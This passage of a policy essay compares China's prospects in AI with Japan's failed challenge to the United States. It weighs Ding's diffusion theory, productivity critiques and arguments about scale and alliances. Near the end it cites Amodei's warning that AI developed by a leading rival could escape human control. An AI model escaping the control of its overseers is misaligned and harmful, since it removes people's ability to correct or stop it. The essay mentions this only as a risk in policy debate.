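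Japan is a good test of this theory because it met the conditions. It led in memory chips, consumer electronics and several kinds of computer hardware, and its leading sectors grew faster than America's from 1960 to 1990. Under the theory, Japan should have become the leading economy, but it did not. In a podcast from the Washington think tank EIG (2024), Ding compared Japan's consumer electronics in those years to China's electric vehicles today.

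Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies instead of leading sectors. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, keeps improving, has a wide range of uses, and can raise productivity across most industries, but its full benefits come only once other technologies have adapted to it. For Ding, the most important step is therefore diffusion, the spread of the technology from its producers to users throughout the economy. This is distinct from invention, the first breakthrough, and innovation, the first practical application.

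New technologies spread slowly. Electrification raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Their effect showed up there in the second half of the 1990s, at least in the United States.

By then Japan was well behind the United States in using computers, although it was still good at making them. The gap in computer use widened during the 1990s, and South Korea, a weaker innovator, overtook Japan. Productivity growth in the industries that produced information technology picked up about as much in Japan as in the United States. The difference in productivity growth between the two countries came from the industries that used the technology, above all services.

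| Measure | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly contribution of computer-using services to labour productivity growth, 1990–95 | just over 0.6 points | just over 0.2 points |
| The same, 1996–2000 | under 0.2 points | over 1.2 points |
| Yearly growth of labour productivity in manufacturing, 1995–2004 | 3.3 percent | 6.1 percent |
| Software engineers with a graduate degree, 2007 | 10 percent | 20 percent |

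The change between the first two rows is the strongest evidence in Ding's case. In the early 1990s these services contributed more to growth in Japan than in the United States, but within a few years the reverse was true. Japanese industry in general began to benefit from information technology after 2000, at least five years later than American industry.

Ding attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of software engineers. The University of Tokyo set up a separate computer science department in 1991, 26 years after Stanford. Central control made it hard for Japanese universities to change what they taught or to work with companies. In the United States, the number of undergraduate computer science degrees awarded each year more than tripled between 1979 and 1989. Yet Americans at the time feared that Japan was ahead in engineers. President Reagan twice told Congress that it was, using counts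 that left out programmers and systems analysts.

The figures on new workers are less conclusive. In 1995, 68 percent more graduates and immigrants entered computing in the United States than in Japan, and by 2001 nearly three times as many did. But the United States had about twice as many people, so Japan was ahead per person in 1995. The American per-person advantage emerged in the late 1990s, when the boom in computer use was already under way, so the boom may have attracted some of those engineers as much as they helped cause it.

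Several scholars argue for a rival explanation, that software and chip design, dominated by Microsoft and Intel, became the leading sector of the 1990s and the United States won because it led there. Ding replies that having the biggest producers does not ensure that the rest of the economy uses their products well, and that both companies slowed adoption by withholding their technical plans. The reply is reasonable, but the United States led in both production and use, so the American boom alone is not enough to tell which theory is right.

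Ding argues that Japan's case counts strongly against the idea that leading sectors are enough for one country to overtake another. He acknowledges that it gives only "muted" support to his own theory, because a country may fail to overtake another for many reasons. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) concludes only that a technological lead does not guarantee lasting dominance, which is hard to dispute.

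### What Ding infers for AI

Ding argues that if AI is a general-purpose technology, the country that first builds the best models may not gain the most from them. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he said the effect on national productivity might not appear until four decades after the advances of the 2010s. Predictions of a sudden change in the balance of power would then be wrong, whichever country led in research.

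He also expected the United States to do better at diffusion. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) reported that China ranked 83rd in the world for access to information technologies such as cloud computing and industrial software, 67 places below the United States. China had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while the United States had 159. Ding set the bar this low to identify places that can train ordinary AI engineers, not stars. China ranked around the world's top ten on innovation indicators but averaged somewhere in the forties on diffusion indicators.

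These numbers measure the conditions for spreading AI rather than how much Chinese firms use it. Ding also grants that China can be very quick with consumer products, such as payment apps, and with projects the state can order and pay for, such as high-speed rail. He expects it to do worse where each firm must decide for itself whether to buy expensive software.

Ding thinks Americans worry about the wrong thing when they try to stop advanced chips and research from reaching China. He wants them to train more people and help smaller firms adopt AI instead. By early 2026 he was worried about his own country. In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview reposted from the South China Morning Post, he contrasted a "diffusion marathon" with an "innovation sprint" towards artificial general intelligence, and said that the Trump administration had done much more to harm than to help America's prospects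 for diffusion over the coming decades.

In a 2025 *Asia Policy* roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues), the reviewers mostly accepted Ding's history but questioned its use. Daniel Drezner objected that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answered that the range of patents mentioning a technology can give researchers an early indication. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted to know in advance what makes a training system effective, rather than infer its effectiveness after a technology has spread. Ding conceded that he had not specified this.

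Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might be a special case, because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own diffusion. This seems the most serious doubt about applying the Japanese case to AI. Ding's account of Japan depends on a shortage of people who could write and adapt software. If AI systems can do much of that work, a country short of engineers may not have to wait as long as Japan did, and the estimate of four decades could be far too long.

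David Kang thought Ding's explanation was wrong. Besides Japan's smaller population, he blamed complacency among governments that put off reforms for a generation and voters who let them. He calculated that Japan's economy grew by 0.97 percent a year between 1990 and 2019, and that ordinary growth of 3 percent would have made it almost five trillion dollars larger. These figures don't explain why Japan grew so slowly, and slow adoption of computers could itself be one of the problems that reform would have fixed.

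Some people accept Ding's test but are less sure of his answer. Hao Chen, interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School, agrees that diffusion ultimately matters more than model performance, but adds that leading in language models does not automatically mean leading in the use of AI in the physical world. In Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), recorded that October, the economist Martin Chorzempa treats the frontier, diffusion at home and diffusion abroad as three separate races. He and his host discuss why China may not be as far ahead in adoption "as many assume". Many people now assume that China leads in adoption, which is a change from Ding's picture of 2024.

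### Strong industries in a weak economy

Michael Pettis (2024), who teaches finance at Peking University, argues in *Will Technology Differentiate China Today from Japan in the 1990s?* that technology had little to do with Japan's trouble. He was responding to Lin Yifu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, who had said that Japan stagnated because it gave up the industrial policy that nurtures new industries, and that China would not make this mistake.

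According to Pettis, Japan did exactly what Lin recommends. By the early 1980s it had invested more than it could use well, and its households received too little of the national income to buy what the economy could produce. The government found it politically difficult to shift income towards households, so it promoted advanced industries instead, hoping that higher productivity would eventually raise demand too. American intelligence analysts described the policy this way in 1986. Japan developed the technology, but consumption still rose slowly, from 63.3 percent of GDP in 1991 to 73.8 percent in 2008. Over the same years, Japan's share of the world economy fell from 15 percent to 7.9 percent.

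China's imbalance is larger than Japan's was, with consumption at 53.4 percent of GDP in 2022. Pettis allows that new technology might make China's adjustment shorter or easier than Japan's, but he objects to people who assume that it must, or who think that China is the first to try.

Richard Katz, a journalist who has long covered the Japanese economy, puts more weight on productivity. Katz (2026), *China Caught In "High-Technology/Low-Productivity Trap"*, takes its central idea from Hammer and Yusuf (2020), *Is China In A High-Tech, Low-Productivity Trap?*, a working paper by economists at the US International Trade Commission. They found that China's scientific advances had not yet produced the productivity gains its government wanted. Katz sees in China the same "dual economy" that Japan had at its peak, with a few excellent export industries alongside a much larger group of inefficient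 ones.

The Chinese industries that alarm foreigners employ few people. Solar energy products account for 1.5 percent of Chinese workers, all cars and car parts for 0.7 percent, and batteries for 0.2 percent. A small workforce is partly a result of high productivity, so these shares prove little by themselves. Comparing manufacturing with farming is more informative. In 2024 manufacturing employed 18 percent of workers and produced 25 percent of GDP, while farming employed 22 percent and produced 7 percent, so a factory worker produced more than four times as much as a farm worker.

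Katz also argues that good practice does not spread from the best Chinese firms to the others, a concern similar to Ding's. His evidence for this is weaker. Between 1998 and 2007, total factor productivity rose by about 115 percent in the top tenth of manufacturing firms and by about 85 percent in the median firm. The gap widened, but an 85 percent rise in nine years does not suggest that ordinary firms were stagnating, and the data are old.

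His more recent figures support the argument better. Total factor productivity added 3.1 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker up to 2009, 1.1 points in the 2010s and almost nothing in 2023 and 2024. The share of manufacturers that do not earn enough to pay interest on their debts rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 11 percent in 2024, and in services it reached 17 percent. As in Japan, these "zombie" firms tie up workers and credit that better companies could use.

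Katz does not predict lost decades for China or think reports of its technological achievements are hype. He concludes by conceding that, barring social upheaval, China's economy is strong enough to support its geopolitical challenge to the West even with all these faults. This concession matters most when applying his argument to AI, which he does not discuss, because developing advanced AI takes money, chips and a fairly small number of skilled people, and a country with inefficient farms and shops may still be able to supply them.

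## What are the objections to comparing China with Japan, and how strong are they?

The most common objection, which follows from Katz's concession, is that China may share Japan's faults and still be a stronger rival than Japan was, because it is so much bigger.

### Size

Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on Asia policy in the Biden administration, accept in the Foreign Affairs article *Underestimating China* (2025) that Washington may have overestimated Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. But they argue that China is the first rival to exceed the United States in size, and that it will remain more formidable than any earlier challenger even if its economy stagnates.

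Campbell and Doshi distinguish size from scale, which they define as the ability to use size to become more productive than rivals. A small country can lead for a time by being first, as Britain did in industry. Then its methods spread, and larger countries apply them to more people and bigger markets. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell by half between 1870 and 1910. Its steel output doubled to 6.5 million tons, but Germany's grew fivefold to 12 million and America's sixfold to 23 million. They think the United States may now be where Britain was a century ago.

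The difference in population supports these objections. An economy's size is its population multiplied by its income per head. Around 1990 Japan had half the American population and 81 percent of American income per head, so its economy was about 40 percent as large (0.5 × 0.81). To match the American economy, Japan would have needed twice the American income per head. China has about four times the American population, so it would need only a quarter of American income per head (4 × 0.25). Japan's failure to become the larger economy is therefore very weak evidence about China's chances of doing so.

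Campbell and Doshi also call China the only competitor in a century whose GDP has passed 70 percent of America's. Whether that is true depends on how one converts the currencies. FRED publishes the World Bank's figures at market exchange rates in *Gross Domestic Product for Japan*, *Gross Domestic Product for United States* and *Gross Domestic Product for China*. StatisticsTimes' *GDP of Japan* (2026) has the older Japanese figures adjusted for purchasing power, or what money buys in each country, and NationStat's *Japonya Gayri Safi Yurtiçi Hasıla* has the recent Chinese ones.

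| GDP as a percentage of the US level | At market exchange rates | At purchasing power |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1990 | 55 | 41 |
| Japan, 1995 | 74 | 39 |
| China, 2024 | 65 | 131 |

The claim is wrong if GDP is measured at market exchange rates. Japan's GDP passed 70 percent of America's in the mid-1990s, and the Nautilus Institute's *Japan* (1997) already gave the 70 percent figure for 1995. China reached 78 percent in 2021 but had dropped below Japan's peak by 2024. At purchasing power parity, the claim holds by a wide margin.

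Purchasing power is the fairer test, because Japan's peak in dollar terms was largely an effect of the strong yen. Between 1990 and 1995 the dollar value of Japan's output rose by 73 percent, while output at constant prices rose by 8 percent. Campbell and Doshi make the same point about China, whose economy looks 15 percent smaller in dollars after a 15 percent fall in its currency, even if it produces the same amount. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) objects that purchasing power is a device for comparing welfare, and that GDP is only one measure of power. Both purchasing power and market exchange rates matter for AI, because a Chinese company pays its engineers and builders at local prices but pays world prices for any chips it imports.

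Size alone is also not enough. India's economy at purchasing power parity is about two and a half times Japan's, yet India trails Japan in chipmaking. In *Balancing a Bigger China*, Doshi says the larger state tends to win only among industrialised states "with comparable productivity". China's income per head is still only about a third of America's, so this rule fits its best industries much better than its economy as a whole. But those industries are very large. Japan at its height roughly matched the American share of world manufacturing, and China now has twice that share. Some of the more startling figures need qualification. Campbell and Doshi put China's shipbuilding capacity at 200 times America's, but in *Allied Scale* Doshi told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that the ratio for warships is only about three to one.

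Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, takes the opposite view in Foreign Affairs' *China's Moment of Weakness*. It warns of a lost decade like Japan's and expects economic pressure to make it hard for China to keep modernising its military and innovating. Campbell and Doshi reply that a country can slow economically and still become more dangerous. Beijing, for example, has moved credit from the collapsing housing market into industry. Pettis would recognise this as what Japan did, with poor results for growth. But a country can have poor growth and strong industries for a long time, and the industries matter more in a rivalry over technology.

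### Ally and adversary

Japan depended on the United States for its defence. Nathan Gardels (2019), in *"Huawei to Hell" recalls Toshiba threat*, says the great dissimilarity is that Japan is a liberal democracy inside the American alliance, while China is neither a democracy nor an ally. China also has nuclear weapons and more than ten times Japan's population.

Gardels was introducing a commentary by Chandran Nair, the head of a Hong Kong think tank, who argues that the United States could put Japan "back in its box" but cannot do the same to China. The main example is the Plaza Accord of 1985, under which Japan let the yen rise against the dollar. Japan also responded to American tariffs in the 1980s by negotiating. Recent events support Nair on China. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* (2026),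 Doshi told a conference that China's restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, had forced the United States to retreat on parts of its trade and export control policy in 2025.

Nair's commentary is less convincing on Japan. It dates Japan's decline from about the time of the accord, but Japan's real output grew by 31 percent between 1985 and 1991. Nicola Nymalm, in *Washington's old 'Japan problem' and the current 'China threat'*, also doubts that the pressure worked. Tariffs and negotiations did little to reduce the trade deficit, which shrank substantially only in the mid to late 1990s, when the Japanese economy was weak. If Japan conceded on procedure but hardly on results, American pressure cannot be the main reason it fell behind.

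The difference in alliances therefore affects how dangerous a Chinese lead would be much more than how likely one is. Americans who misjudged Japan in 1987 were misjudging a country that hosted American bases. Even the worst security scandal of the time, the Toshiba affair, turned out to be less serious than it first appeared. Nair recalls that Richard Armitage, then an assistant secretary of defense, admitted within a year that the Soviet navy already had quiet propellers three years before Toshiba sold it anything. Being wrongly relaxed about China could be a far more dangerous mistake.

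Nymalm accepts that Japan was an ally and China is not, but draws the opposite lesson from most people who cite this difference. Nymalm argues that the alliance kept the mistrust of the 1980s from spreading into security, and that nothing comparable holds the United States and China together. Careless talk of China as an alien and hostile civilisation is therefore more dangerous than such talk was with Japan, because it can help make China an enemy. Nymalm was writing after Kiron Skinner, a State Department official, had described China as America's first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian", which overlooked Japan both in the Second World War and in the 1980s.

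Being outside the alliance also makes China's task harder. Japan could buy American technology, license American designs and sell in the American market. The United States now tries to keep its best AI chips from China, and some of its allies can help. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) counts Japan among the partners that have advanced AI of their own or control key inputs to the AI supply chain. Campbell and Doshi's proposal also relies on allies. The United States and its main partners have a combined economy of about $60 trillion at market rates, compared with China's $18 trillion. Doshi concedes that this advantage is "entirely theoretical" until the allies act together, and President Trump's tariffs on them have made joint action harder.

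### Did the alarm prevent what it predicted?

If fear drove Americans to improve, Japan's failure to overtake them doesn't show that the fear was foolish. Samuel Huntington made the classic version of this argument in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?* (1988). He counted five waves of American worry about decline since the 1950s, the fifth being that of 1988. He rejected the thesis that the country was declining, but wrote that "the declinists play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2026). Campbell and Doshi also cite Huntington, and conclude that complacency is the greater risk.

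No outcome could count against Huntington's argument, because the pessimists would be right if America declined and could take credit for preventing decline if it didn't. The claim becomes testable only when someone identifies what the alarm made Americans do and shows that it helped.

If the alarm over Japan helped rescue the American chip industry, the most obvious way was through SEMATECH, a chipmaking consortium that would hardly have existed without it. *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies and found that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year in total. Irwin and Klenow attribute the cut to members sharing results and no longer duplicating each other's work. That would be a gain in efficiency, but much less than rescuing an industry,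 and companies that save this much by cooperating have a good reason to pay for the cooperation themselves.

The 1986 chip agreement also has a mixed record. Foreign companies did reach 20 percent of the Japanese market at the end of 1992, but the minimum prices made memory chips more expensive for American computer makers. The United States had wanted to save its own memory chip makers, but it ended up helping new South Korean competitors such as Samsung, which took much of the DRAM business when Japan's hold on it weakened.

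The American recovery had mostly other causes than the alarm. Frey attributes much of it to antitrust policy, and IBM began separating software from hardware in 1968, a decade before the alarm. Ding's explanation, the growth in software engineers, is easier to reconcile with Huntington's view that the alarm helped, because Reagan did use the fear of Japan to argue for training more of them. Yet the number of computer science degrees was already rising at the start of the 1980s, and students had many other reasons to choose a growing field. The alarm probably helped a little in some areas, including Strategic Computing's work on parallel machines, but this evidence falls far short of showing that Japan would have won without it.

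The public has not become better at judging rivals through practice, either. The American Interest's *A Case of Terminal Decline* (2014) reports a poll in which 55 percent expected China to be the world's biggest economic force by 2024, and only 20 percent expected the United States to be. The majority was wrong if the two economies are compared at market exchange rates, but right if they are compared by purchasing power.

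### China's record in AI

One objection is that China's AI companies are already close behind the leaders, whereas Japan's big AI project ended with machines that no company wanted to sell. This is the objection that most directly challenges Frey and Osborne's 2020 claim that China looked less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had in computers.

How close Chinese AI companies are to American ones depends a good deal on the measure. Companies in both countries have models they have not released, and a developer can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. Still, the 2020 picture of Chinese companies mostly copying American ones from far behind is out of date, and Frey himself had moved away from it by 2025.

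Frey and Osborne's forecast has held up in a narrow sense, because the best models are still American. A defender could add that a country good at catching up and poor at inventing would be a close second, as China is. But their reasoning has held up badly. They expected progress to wait for a breakthrough in learning from less data, and they expected China's plentiful data to keep it using methods that were nearing their limits. Those methods had much more room to improve than Frey and Osborne thought.

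Their evidence on invention, that none of the 100 most cited patents were Chinese, is also dated. Campbell and Doshi now say that China has more active patents than the United States and produces more top-cited scientific papers a year. The patent count measures quantity, so it does not answer the point about citations, but the count of top-cited papers comes closer. Doshi told Schneider that some of the statistics are probably manipulated and that the two countries are "probably about even" in these categories. Even if China is only level with the United States in highly cited science, it is hard to describe as a mere imitator.

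The Japanese precedent is weak evidence that China cannot build advanced AI. It better supports Ding's doubt that China will use AI well across its economy, because benchmark scores don't measure that.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Ding's argument depends on AI resembling electricity and computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Over decades, a lead of a few months in building models hardly matters. But such a lead could matter a great deal if AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors, because the gains would then come inside a few companies before the rest of the economy had adopted anything.

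Suppose, for example, that some measure of AI ability doubles every six months and one country is three months behind. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's (2 to the power of 3/6). If AI-assisted research cuts the doubling time to one month and the follower stays three months behind, the leader's systems become eight times as capable (2 to the power of 3), even though the gap in months hasn't changed. The follower might also fall more than three months behind if better systems speed up the leader's research first, or it might catch up if copying results takes fewer resources than finding them.

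Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, bases a policy on the size of this lead in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What* (2026) sets out the essay's argument about China. Amodei wants democracies to slow AI development, but by no more than the lead their companies hold over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that if those projects took the lead, they would risk AI escaping human control, and that even if it did not escape, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

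Such a policy depends on knowing how long the lead is. A lead of only a few months leaves little room for a slowdown. American companies may have a longer lead in unreleased models, but outsiders have no good way to check.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what a country would lead in. One might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. To turn a better model into drones, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the crews and move the equipment to where the fighting is. He finds the panic hard to justify on physical computing power, because the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China by available estimates, though definitions of a data centre vary.

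This is a fair demand, and it would have been useful in the 1980s, when "losing to Japan" could refer to memory chips, supercomputers or the sale of Rockefeller Center. Drones are a poor example for Amodei because manufacturing is already China's greatest strength. Bauschard himself gives a better example, cyberattacks. A system that could break into American weapons and infrastructure would be a serious advantage if no American system could stop it. Unlike drones, such software needs no factories, and its owner can spread it as quickly as they wish.

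Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey China. The charge is too strong, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei first mentions the danger of losing control and then discusses military domination only for the case where Chinese developers keep control of their AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to Ding's view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities, and they expect those effects to spread over decades. They also see a gap between how well AI does on benchmarks and how useful it is in real work.

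Narayanan and Kapoor's view is easier to believe about hospitals and armies than about AI companies, which are small, have every reason to adopt their own products, and do a lot of work, such as programming, that a computer can check. Research could therefore accelerate well before the economy does. But Narayanan and Kapoor give reason to doubt that faster research would quickly add to national power, because ministries, factories and military officers would still put the results to use at their usual speed. Cyberattack is the most likely exception.

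A large American lead over China would carry its own danger, one the United States did not face with Japan. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.
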